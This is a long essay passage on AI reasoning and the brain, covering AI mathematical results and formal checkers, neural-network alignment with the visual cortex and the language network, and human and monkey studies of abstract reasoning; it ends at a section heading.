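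AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, depends heavily on search. An LLM proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each new version, and the system makes further changes to the best ones. The LLM's weights stay fixed throughout. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial in which mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution in 23 cases, equalled it in 36, and fell short in the other 8.

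Novikov and colleagues (2025) built AlphaEvolve and tested it by removing its parts one at a time. The results got worse without the repeated selection of the best programs, and also when the system used only a small language model. The trained model and the search both contributed, so neither alone accounts for the whole result.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, allows a rough comparison of results with and without a formal checker. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems. One of them, AlphaProof, searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language whose proofs can be checked by computer, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 a version of Gemini solved five of six within the time limit of four and a half hours, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The problems were different, and the 2025 model still explored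 several lines of thought in parallel. But the score rose after DeepMind stopped using Lean, which is hard to explain if most of the reasoning had come from the checker.

### What people contributed

The amount of human guidance varied widely. In a comparison that Torres summarises, Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes notes that Alpöge worked repeatedly with Claude over months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge's direction may have been essential, because he chose the overall strategy and Claude had failed in August. But nobody has published a controlled comparison, and Claude may have improved in the meantime.

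In September 2026, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, resolving another Millennium Prize problem. Credit for the proof is hard to divide because the model used an approach that two mathematicians had developed, as Scientific American reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. A dispute over the proof's origins followed, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. However the dispute is resolved, a proof that carries out other people's strategy is better evidence of technical skill than of the ability to find a new approach.

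In the three main cases, people had posed the problem long before, so the results do not test the part of science that McClelland emphasised, which is noticing that a problem exists. Guidance can explain some of the successes, but not the 3-SAT algorithm, for which a model found the central idea without help.

The models also learned from human work in their training data. A number theorist quoted by Kakaes says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians learn from the same literature, so this does not disqualify the result, but gradient descent started from a record of reasoning that the people who first developed mathematics did not have.

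### Whether the results support hybrid systems

Marcus's point about code interpreters applies to Lean too, because its kernel is a symbolic program that people wrote. Lean also has commands that fill in routine steps by symbolic calculation. If the most impressive results in mathematics come from a network joined to such a program, supporters of hybrid systems can credit the combination.

Long proofs are the best support for this claim. If a model made only one mistake in every 10,000 definitions and lemmas, the original Riemann proof, which depends on nearly 1.5 million of them, would contain about 150 mistakes. Any one of these might invalidate the proof, and people could not have found them by reading 250,000 pages. Without a symbolic checker, the proof would have been worth very little, even if most of it was right.

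The main reply is that the kernel only accepts or rejects proofs and cannot distinguish a promising approach from a useless one. The ideas, such as imitating repeated zeros with theta lifts, come from the trained model, which also writes the code and selects what to try after a failure. Writing Lean also requires the model to use variables correctly, since the kernel rejects an argument that binds one wrongly. Mathematicians also use calculators, computer algebra and Lean, and nobody concludes that these tools do their reasoning.

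Fortnow's change of mind supports this reply. In 2022 he suggested combining machine learning with symbolic mathematical tools to make up for the networks' weak reasoning, since they failed even at adding up long lists of numbers. He hoped for a system that would fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he had failed to imagine models finding the proofs themselves.

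A checker also certifies only the formal proof it is given. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not match the written proof, so the formal proof can be correct while the written one remains unchecked. A Lean certificate shows that the final result is sound, but not how the model arrived at it.

The results fit a modest version of the hybrid view, that a trained model should have exact tools for checking and calculation. They count against the claim that a network needs hand-built symbolic machinery to come up with abstract ideas. A sharper test would give the same model the same research problems with and without a checker and code, and compare the ideas as well as the success rates.

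### Proteins and everyday research

In an experimental science, no program can certify the answer. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes one such case, in which the task was to design new proteins that attach to chosen target molecules, as many drugs do. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, used reasoning and code to work out designs. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, proteins from these designs showed evidence of binding across five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, November 2026).

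An arbitrary protein will almost never bind a given target, so the success rate is far above chance. GPT-6.2 had help from specialised models, which makes it harder to tell how much biology it understands. That help matters less for the question about gradient descent, because the specialised models also learn by gradient descent. The larger limitation is that the targets were given in advance. A protein that binds confirms a prediction, but the work did not require forming a new theory of binding or revising one that had failed.

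OpenAI has also measured how well its agents do ordinary research work. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October they completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The trend is hard to interpret because researchers decide which tasks to hand over. It understates the improvement if they now hand over harder tasks, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks suit the agents. Tasks of a few hours also reveal little about how well agents can choose a research direction, and models still show weaknesses in judgment and originality.

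Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including AI research itself. Williams raises the possibility that the ability won't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. Models get far less practice at laboratory experiments than at problems a computer can grade. This shortage of practice may matter little if skill at finding proofs carries over to designing experiments. Otherwise, progress in the experimental sciences will depend on how quickly people can run experiments.

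## How closely trained networks resemble the brain in vision and language

There is good evidence that trained networks resemble the visual cortex to some extent. But the resemblance stops growing well before the networks stop improving, and a high resemblance score can be partly due to how researchers measure it.

### The first match with monkey visual cortex

The ventral visual stream is a chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition. It runs from V1, where many neurons respond to edges, through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where activity reveals which object an animal is looking at. In the early 2010s researchers could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well but had little success with IT. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) looked for networks that were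 good at recognising objects, then checked whether those networks also predicted the responses of IT neurons.

The researchers recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of macaque monkeys while the animals viewed 5,760 images of objects such as faces, cars and tables. The objects varied in position, size and angle, and were set against unrelated backgrounds. The researchers then ran the same images through thousands of small networks. The correlation between a network's accuracy and its ability to predict IT responses was 0.55 among networks with randomly chosen settings and 0.78 among networks that a search had optimised for accuracy. The best of the optimised networks predicted the neurons' responses as well as networks that a search had optimised to predict them.

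A larger network that matched human accuracy predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in inferior temporal (IT) cortex, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Explainable variance is the part of a neuron's response that depends on the image, not on random variation between viewings. The network's second-to-last layer best matched visual area V4. A hypothetical model given every object's category predicted IT responses less well, so sorting objects into the same categories does not fully explain the network's match to IT.

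This result is weaker support for gradient descent than it may seem, because Yamins and colleagues drew the network's filters at random instead of training them by gradient descent. They used a search to choose settings such as the number of layers and the range of the random values. Later studies found similar matches in networks trained by gradient descent. If such different methods both produce networks that resemble the brain, much of the resemblance probably comes from the task and the layered design.

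### Whether better vision networks are more brain-like

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks that varied in size, design and amount of training data. They measured neural alignment with regressions that predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also measured behavioural alignment, which is high if a network confuses the same objects as primates do. The maximum score on both measures is 1.

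They fitted a curve to each measure, with C standing for training compute in units of 10¹³ operations:

- Neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)
- Behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

| Training operations | Neural alignment | Behavioural alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10²² | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Neural alignment cannot exceed 0.48 on this curve, whereas behavioural alignment keeps rising towards 1. The curves may not hold far beyond the range of networks tested, but within that range, the networks' mistakes kept becoming more like those of primates after their inner activity had almost stopped becoming more like the brain's.

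Training without labels led to a similar plateau. Convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image, aligned fairly well with the brain even before training. Vision transformers started lower and needed more data, but both ended up at similar levels. A network's architecture can therefore provide some of the resemblance that would otherwise have to come from training.

In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the comparison to eight datasets, including human brain scans and recordings of the brain's electrical and magnetic activity from outside the head. Neural alignment levelled off in all eight as pretraining grew. The largest gains came from using more brain data to fit the regression. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves approached a perfect score as brain data increased.

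The height of the plateau partly reflects a shortage of brain recordings, so it is not a fixed limit on how similar networks and brains can be. The plateau still matters because, with the same brain data, further pretraining did little to improve the regression's predictions of brain activity.

### How alignment can level off and still track ability

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with these results. It compared ready-made models, 594 for vision and 36 for language, with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. The vision models received the photographs, and the language models received captions for them. More capable models aligned better with the brain, with a correlation between capability and alignment of 0.53 for vision models and 0.89 for language models.

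The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a correlation measures how consistently two quantities rise together, not how much they rise. Neural alignment increases at each level of compute in the table above, so the rank correlation between them is perfect, even though the last hundredfold increase in compute adds only 0.02 to alignment. Gokce and colleagues also found that more accurate networks aligned better, with diminishing returns among the best ones. Shen and colleagues found that a curve with diminishing returns fitted their data slightly better than a straight line. A correlation of 0.53 also means that accuracy accounts for only about 28% of the variation in alignment across vision models.

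The studies also used different methods. Gokce and Schrimpf trained their networks under controlled conditions and fitted regressions to the recordings. The survey used models trained by many groups and measured alignment using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a related method to RSA that, like RSA, involves no fitting.

Among the language models, alignment with brain activity correlated at 0.76 with scores on hard mathematics problems. This does not establish that better reasoners are more brain-like, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and the people in the scanner were only looking at photographs. The 2026 ICML version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* cautions that the language results reflect the meaning of visual scenes. Testing for shared reasoning would require recording brain activity while people reason.

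Shen and colleagues also followed some models through training. In the language models, alignment was stable after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half their eventual level. In the 2025 version, they suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary stepping stone to ability. In the 2026 version, they add evidence that past alignment predicts later performance better than past performance predicts later alignment, but they describe alignment more cautiously as an early correlate of learning. The cautious description is better, because a network may learn common features of its data early and take longer to learn how to use them. Alignment would then come first even if it contributed nothing to performance.

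### Language models and the language network

The brain's language network is a group of frontal and temporal areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond selectively to language. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared it with eight language models at 34 points in their training. The models had from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. In most comparisons the researchers used 128 units from each model, chosen because they responded more to sentences than to a control such as lists of non-words. Neuroscientists find the language network in people the same way. In an earlier paper, *The LLM Language Network*, the same group identified such units in 18 LLMs and showed, by disabling them, that they play a causal role in language.

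Alignment barely changed during the first 128 million tokens. It then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and levelled off. Larger models followed much the same course as smaller ones. When the number of units was held constant, model size did not reliably predict alignment.

The researchers compared this course with two kinds of ability that *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules, such as the rule that makes "the keys are" correct and "the keys is" incorrect. Functional competence is the use of language to understand and act in the world, which draws on knowledge and reasoning. Formal competence tracked alignment closely and levelled off after about 4 billion tokens, but functional competence kept improving long after alignment had stopped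 improving.

Language models that predicted the next word better also aligned better with the brain, but only for about the first 2 billion tokens of training. People slow down at words they find hard to predict, and early in training the models made larger errors on the same words. As the models became better than people at predicting text, their errors matched reading times less well. In vision, by contrast, behavioural alignment continued to rise with scale. However, the vision result concerns mistakes, such as confusing a dog with a bear, while the language result concerns slower reading at surprising words, which is a different kind of behaviour.

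AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the language network mainly handles linguistic structure, while other parts of the brain handle reasoning and world knowledge. If so, the plateau does not show that LLMs reason differently from people, because the comparison left out the areas people reason with. Resemblance to the language network is still a poor guide to reasoning, since the models' functional competence improved while that resemblance did not increase.

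### What a high score can hide

Untrained language models scored about half as high as trained ones on resemblance to the brain. AlKhamissi and colleagues traced much of the untrained models' score to how they combine information across words. Even an untrained network that averaged the words scored higher than one that used only the last word.

Such scores can come from something as simple as sentence length. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reported in 2024 that, for one widely used set of brain scans, untrained models predicted nothing beyond what a sentence's length and its position in the passage could predict. Because brain activity and an untrained network's activity both change with sentence length, a regression can link the two even if the network represents nothing about the sentence's meaning.

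The choice of test sentences also affects the score. If researchers fit the regression on some sentences from a passage and test it on others, it can exploit whatever neighbouring sentences have in common. When AlKhamissi and colleagues held out whole topics for testing, the trained models' raw scores fell by half and the untrained models' scores fell further. The trained models still scored about twice as high as the untrained ones, so simple confounds do not explain all of the alignment.

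As another check, they gave the models random tokens but still compared them with brain responses to real text. The regression score dropped, as it should, but CKA scores were similar for real and random text, and were even higher for untrained models than for trained ones. This calls for caution about the survey of 630 models, although that survey used responses to photographs and found similar patterns with other measures.

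A network can also predict brain activity that has little to do with the task. Suppose most of the activity in a visual area depends on an image's brightness, and only a small part depends on which object the image shows. A network layer that tracked only brightness could predict most of the activity and still be useless for recognising objects.

Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, devised a stricter test. They translated brain activity into the format of one layer of a vision network, substituted it for that layer's own activity, and ran the rest of the network on it. If visual area V4 corresponds to a middle layer, V4 activity from a monkey looking at a car should make the network output "car" even though the network was never given the image. In two sets of human brain scans, the network identified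 objects from the substituted activity more often than chance. The information in the brain and the network was therefore similar enough for the network to use the brain's.

Earlier studies had paired early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers, but in Sexton and Love's test every area, even V1, worked best with the later layers. They propose that IT sends information about the object back to earlier areas. Recordings from monkeys supported this, because object information in IT predicted later object information in V4 before the reverse was true. The vision network they used has no such feedback, so it works differently from the brain despite its good score.

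### Predicting the network from the brain

A regression from network to brain can succeed even if the network represents much that the brain doesn't. For example, if a brain area represents shape and colour, and a network represents shape, colour and background texture, the network can predict everything in the brain area. Only a regression from brain to network would reveal that the brain area can't predict the network's texture units.

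Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues carried out such a test with 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 that included drawings and outlines. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the vision networks predicted the recorded neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' units less well. Predictions from one brain to another did not show this imbalance. Without that comparison, the failure could be explained by the fact that electrodes record only a small fraction of an animal's neurons.

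The units that did match the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. The result therefore supports the view that networks share some features with the brain but recognise objects partly by other means. This weakens the argument from resemblance more than a low score would, because a network's success at recognising objects then does not show that it learned as the brain did.

### Critics and defenders

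Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) made the broadest criticism of alignment scores in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. They say the case for networks as the best models of human vision rests on the networks' accuracy with photographs and their ability to predict people's errors and brain signals. They object that these comparisons do not show which features of an image produce a good prediction. They want experiments that change one feature at a time, as psychologists do.

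Many networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than people do when classifying objects. When an image combines the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant, people nearly always see a cat, but many of these networks classify it as an elephant. Ordinary photographs don't reveal this difference because the shape and texture match the same animal. Not all larger networks have this weakness. Google researchers reported in 2023 that a vision transformer with 22 billion weights chose shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people.

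In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) agreed that networks often reach human accuracy by strategies that differ from people's, and argued that this problem was getting worse as networks grew. They proposed changing the data and the learning algorithms. In *Thinking beyond the ventral stream*, Summerfield and Thompson (2023) also wanted to keep deep learning, but with tasks closer to those that vision evolved for, such as understanding a scene and preparing to act.

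Schrimpf and several colleagues, who also defended the networks, replied that the critics offered no alternative models and avoided the public benchmarks on which models could be compared. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language* that networks are a way to express many different hypotheses about the brain. On this view, the failure of one network is evidence against that network but not against the others.

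Bowers and colleagues answered that they had proposed abandoning only the habit of emphasising successful predictions and playing down failures, not networks themselves. They also held that a model should explain vision as well as predict it. Both sides have a point. A neuroscientist who has to choose a model needs the best one available, even if it is flawed. But being the best available does not justify inferring from a network's resemblance to the brain that it can reason, and Schrimpf and Gokce later found that larger versions of current networks will not close the gap with the brain.

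### Removing brain alignment from language models

All these studies measure brain alignment without testing whether a model needs it. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove it from three fairly small language models: BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion weights. They used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

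The researchers added an output to each model that learned to predict the brain scans. They reversed the sign of this output's gradient before it reached the rest of the model, so that training removed whatever information made the predictions possible. They also kept training the model to predict text through a second output. As a control, they trained other copies of the models the same way but shuffled the order of the scans, which broke the link between the text and the brain activity.

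The researchers then compared the models on more than 200 datasets that test how much linguistic information a simple classifier can extract from a model's activity. They kept only the pairs in which alignment had fallen and the ability to predict text had not. Overall, the models that had lost alignment did significantly worse than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama but narrowly missed significance for GPT-2 with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055). With the radio stories, GPT-2's results were inconsistent because the procedure had removed less of its alignment. The losses were clearest in grammar and meaning, and the models also did worse on reasoning tasks. However, no single category showed a significant difference when averaged across models and datasets.

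Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence, but a more modest explanation also fits. Brain activity during reading carries information about words and grammar, so removing everything in the model that predicts this activity also removes some of that information. The shuffled scans control for the disruption caused by the procedure but not for this loss. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to remove an equal amount of linguistic information that does not help predict brain activity.

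Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the scans better. These models beat the controls in every setting, but they did not always beat the original models. Gokce and colleagues similarly trained a vision transformer on brain data. Its average alignment with the brain rose from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Alignment also rose and accuracy fell in the four other vision networks they tested.

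## How human and monkey brains carry out abstract reasoning

Most comparisons between language models and the brain use the language network, but people seem to do abstract reasoning in other brain areas. Brain scans and studies of brain damage show roughly which areas take part. Recordings from neurons in monkeys reveal more about how such areas work, though only for much simpler tasks.

### Logic outside the language network

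Many philosophers and linguists have held that people think in the language they speak. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that it mainly serves to share thoughts, because people can lose either ability and keep the other. Logic is a hard case for this view, since logical arguments look so much like sentences. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, scanned the brains of 29 adults, each of whom did at least one of three tasks:

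- Induction (17 people): work out the rule that turns one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. After eight problems, the researchers revealed the rule and the participants applied it to two more lists.
- Deduction (23 people): judge whether a conclusion follows. An easy example is "If the block is large, it is not yellow. The block is large. So it is not yellow." In a harder one, the block is yellow, so it is not large.
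- Patterns (17 people): find the odd one out among four geometric designs. The hard version requires both induction and deduction, whereas people can solve the easy version at a glance.

The researchers located each person's language network by finding the brain areas that responded more to sentences than to made-up words, then measured how much more this network responded to the demanding part of each task.

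| Comparison | Extra response (% signal change) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences and made-up words | 1.55 | < 0.0001 |
| Finding a rule and applying it | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy deductions | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard and easy patterns | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Finding a rule had a significant effect on the language network, but only about a sixth as large as the effect of sentences. The network responded strongly to both easy and hard deductions because people had to read both. It responded no more strongly to the hard ones, but this doesn't settle whether language contributes to deduction, because subtracting one condition from the other would cancel out any contribution that language made equally to both.

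Induction and the pattern task instead activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of effortful problem solving. Harder deductions increased activity in several other frontal and parietal areas, but not in this network. A preprint from the same group, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, describes a network of frontal areas that responds to deduction, induction, pattern problems, multiplication and division. It is separate from the language and multiple demand networks and from the networks for reasoning about physical objects and other people. If this is right, deduction and induction both draw on this abstract reasoning network, and induction also draws on the multiple demand network.

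### Two people who reason with almost no grammar

Scans show which brain areas are active during a task but not which are necessary for it. Kean and colleagues therefore also tested two men with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had extensive damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere. They performed at or near chance on several tests of grammar and had great trouble working out who did what to whom in sentences such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

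On the number task, S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Neither score differed significantly from those of 40 healthy controls of similar age. On a standard test of choosing the missing piece of a pattern, they solved 25 and 26 of 30 problems, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages. G.S. could also use diagrams to explain some of the rules, including one that reversed the order of the numbers.

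Two patients are enough to disprove the claim that every adult needs grammar for this kind of reasoning. But they could not do the deduction task, because it was in words, so the evidence is strongest for induction. Both had learned to speak, and presumably to reason, before their injuries, so the results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason.

### Evidence that ties reasoning to language

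Larger studies of aphasia, however, seem to link impaired language with worse reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) compared survivors of left-hemisphere strokes with and without aphasia. Those with aphasia scored 35% when arranging pictures to tell a story, compared with 61% for those without. In another test, 81 patients sorted cards by an unstated rule that changed without warning. Patients with aphasia completed an average of 2.6 of the six rounds, compared with 4.4 for the others. Patients who understood speech better also tended to sort better, with a correlation of 0.46.

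Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas along with the language network. This is a serious problem for the picture study, where the damage was about four times as large in patients with aphasia. Baldo and colleagues adjusted for the size of the damage but not for its location. The patients with aphasia also scored 20 percentage points lower on spotting what was missing from a picture, a task that required little reasoning. That difference was not statistically significant after the adjustment, but it weakens the evidence that the impairment was specific to reasoning.

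Baldo and colleagues also describe a woman they call Chelsea, who was born deaf, had no exposure to language until she was 32, and then learned many words but very little grammar. On a test of visual patterns, she solved every item that required only completing a picture, but just 20% of those that required relating one change to another. She did well on several other visual tasks, so she did not have a general difficulty with tests. But she had no schooling either, which might matter more for abstract puzzles than for jigsaws. Her case suggests that language may help people learn to reason, even if adults reason outside the language network.

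Another argument comes from inner speech. Repeating nonsense syllables makes some reasoning tasks harder, while tapping a rhythm interferes much less. Kean and colleagues object that many of these experiments do not make the two distractions equally difficult, and that repeating syllables mostly occupies brain areas for hearing and producing speech. They accept that words can help people store intermediate results, as diagrams and written numbers do.

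Older brain scans also seem to conflict with the new ones. *Deductive‐reasoning brain networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) combined results from 38 articles on deduction and found activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains part of the language network. However, the analysis compared deduction with a baseline, so some of that activity could come from reading the problems. The abstract reasoning network might also be so close to the language network that averaging across people blurs the two.

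A deeper objection is that the language network may not contain all of language. Drijvers, Small and Skipper argue that language is widely distributed across the brain and that the areas it uses vary with context. If they are right, reasoning outside the core network could still involve language. The cases of S.A. and G.S. make it unlikely that reasoning depends on grammar, but they can't rule out a role for word meanings.

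### How neurons reuse the parts of a task

A scanner measures the combined activity of many thousands of neurons, so it can't show how they represent a rule. Recordings from monkeys can, at least for simple tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained two monkeys to judge a coloured shape on a screen and answer by looking at one of four targets. There were three tasks:

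| Task | Judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shape task | Rabbit-like or T-like | Upper left or lower right |
| Colour task | Red or green | Upper right or lower left |
| Combined task | Red or green | Lower right or upper left |

The combined task pairs the colour task's judgement with the shape task's eye movements. The researchers looked for shared subspaces to find out whether the brain also builds the combined task from those parts or represents each task separately.

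A subspace is a set of directions in which the activity of a group of neurons can vary. Suppose two neurons normally fire 10 times a second. A red shape adds 2 to both rates, and a green shape subtracts 2 from both. Preparing to look to the upper left adds 3 to the first neuron's rate and subtracts 3 from the second's. Preparing to look to the lower right does the opposite.

| Colour and movement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
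|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, upper left | 15 | 9 | 24 | 6 |
| Red, lower right | 9 | 15 | 24 | −6 |
| Green, upper left | 11 | 5 | 16 | 6 |
| Green, lower right | 5 | 11 | 16 | −6 |

Neither neuron alone reliably reveals the colour. For example, the first fires at 9 for one red case and 11 for one green case. But the sum of the two rates always reveals the colour, and their difference reveals the movement. On a graph of one rate against the other, changing the colour moves the activity along one diagonal, and changing the movement moves it along the other. Each diagonal is a one-dimensional subspace. If the sum also reveals the colour in a different task, the two tasks share the colour subspace.

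Tafazoli and colleagues recorded from 1,081 neurons in five brain regions. They trained a program to read the colour from neural activity in the colour task, then applied it to the combined task. It read the colour better than chance in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain, although the two tasks required different eye movements. A program trained to read eye movements in the shape task also worked in the combined task. On individual trials of the combined task, activity in the shared colour subspace predicted later activity in the shared movement subspace. The brain therefore seemed to perform the combined task by linking two processes that it also used in other tasks.

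The tasks changed without warning, so the monkeys had to work out from their rewards which one they were doing. When the combined task followed a run of the shape task and then the colour task, the program's accuracy at reading colour rose from 64% to 69% between the 40th and 110th trials. Its accuracy at reading shape, which no longer mattered, fell from 53% to 49%, where chance was 50%. Both changes are small, but they are in the direction that would help the monkeys.

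The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, so the experiment does not test whether shared parts make a new task easier to learn. The review *Cognitive Control* describes some evidence from experiments with people, who followed new combinations of familiar rules correctly on the first attempt. Programs trained on brain scans of practised combinations could recognise the same rules in scans of new combinations, again from activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex.

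The brain does not always reuse parts across tasks, however. In the monkeys, the colour subspace carried over less well in three other regions and not significantly in the striatum. Bhandari and colleagues found in *Task structure tailors the geometry of neural representations* that most of the task information in people's lateral prefrontal cortex did not carry over from one set of conditions to another. In one of their tasks, people had to memorise every answer separately, so there was little to share. The brain may reuse parts when doing so helps with a task and keep tasks separate when reuse would cause confusion.

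### Drawing strokes as symbols

Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex*, looked for something closer to the symbols that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. They trained two macaques to trace simple figures on a touchscreen, and with practice each monkey developed its own way of drawing each shape in one stroke. The researchers then tested for three properties of a symbol while recording from eight areas of the frontal cortex. In each area they recorded about 48 signals, each from a single neuron or a few combined. All three properties were strongest in the ventral premotor cortex, an area involved in planning movements.

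The first property is invariance, which means that a symbol stays the same when irrelevant details change. The monkeys drew each shape with much the same stroke at different sizes and places on the screen, although this required different muscle activity. During planning, activity in the ventral premotor cortex depended on the stroke but hardly on its location. A program trained to recognise the planned stroke from this activity at some locations could also recognise it at others. In part of the prefrontal cortex, activity depended mostly on location.

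A symbol should also belong to a distinct category. The researchers showed the monkeys figures that changed gradually from one practised shape into another, such as from a U to a circle. The monkeys switched abruptly from one stroke to the other, whereas tracing what they saw would have changed their drawings gradually. They drew the same figure near the boundary sometimes as a U and sometimes as a circle, and activity in the ventral premotor cortex before they started drawing differed depending on which stroke they were about to make. Because the image was identical, this difference can't be a response to the image itself.

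Finally, symbols should recombine. The monkeys copied new, complex figures that they could have divided into strokes in several ways. More than 74% of the strokes each monkey drew in these figures matched one in its own repertoire, while fewer than 21% matched one in the other monkey's. Just before a stroke, activity in the ventral premotor cortex was similar whether the stroke was part of a complex figure or stood alone.

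These tests are convincing evidence that the monkeys drew with reusable units of action. Because the two monkeys drew the same shapes differently, they must have learned their particular strokes, though the tendency to divide movements into units might be innate. The experiment shows that a brain can acquire symbol-like parts through practice, but it doesn't show what learning rule the brain uses.

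Strokes are still very different from the symbols of logic. Drawing a circle and then a line produces the same picture as drawing them in the reverse order, whereas "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" mean different things. The task did not require variable binding, in which an item takes on an abstract role such as "the one who loves". Tian and colleagues note that animal behaviour may also lack relations between relations and the recursion that lets people place one phrase inside another of the same kind. Carey (2023), in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?*, doubts that animals without language have mental symbols for words such as "or" and "not".

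The location surprised other neuroscientists too. In Schenkman's *Cortical area remixes macaques' knowledge blocks to solve new problems* (2026), Charlie Wilson, who was not involved in the work, says earlier studies had linked abstract rules to the prefrontal cortex. The ventral premotor cortex may matter here because the task depended on skilled movement. Schenkman also reports that a January 2026 preprint from the same group describes a kind of grammar for strokes in another frontal area, the pre-supplementary motor area. This finding is more relevant to reasoning because it concerns how the brain arranges symbols, not only which ones it has.

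### What trained networks have in common with these brains

The separation of language from reasoning has a close parallel in LLMs. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most. On average, two tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of these neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds.

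The researchers then replaced the activity of these neurons with their activity on a slightly altered problem that had a different answer. Doing this to the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points on other language tasks, but by less than half a point on reasoning tasks. The models made grammatical errors but could still mostly reason, much like S.A. and G.S. The older model GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from the other tasks but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

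LLMs learn almost everything from text, so a network can learn to reason through language without using its language neurons to reason. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) calls it unclear whether the computation behind a written chain of thought is linguistic.

Artificial networks can also share subspaces between tasks. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks, each trained on five choice tasks at once. Four of the tasks used largely overlapping subspaces. The fifth, which required memory because it presented its options one after another, used a nearly separate subspace. Tafazoli and colleagues had designed their experiment partly because earlier artificial networks reused parts in this way. Researchers have also reported symbol-like circuits in LLMs, which may be a counterpart to the monkeys' strokes.

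These parallels are weak evidence about how brains learn, since many learning methods might find the same good solutions, as Cannell argued about features in vision. But they weaken the claim that designers must build such an organisation into a network.

Other findings have no obvious counterpart in LLMs. Han and colleagues treated all formal reasoning as one category, so their results show no division like the one between the multiple demand network and the abstract reasoning network. The multiple demand network also responds to very different kinds of effort, including remembering which squares in a grid lit up, and it is unclear what would do the same in an LLM. The order of learning also differs. Infants seem to generalise from examples well before they can speak, although researchers disagree about when they can first make deductions. LLMs mostly master grammar early in training and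 keep improving at reasoning long afterwards.

### From seconds of thought to months

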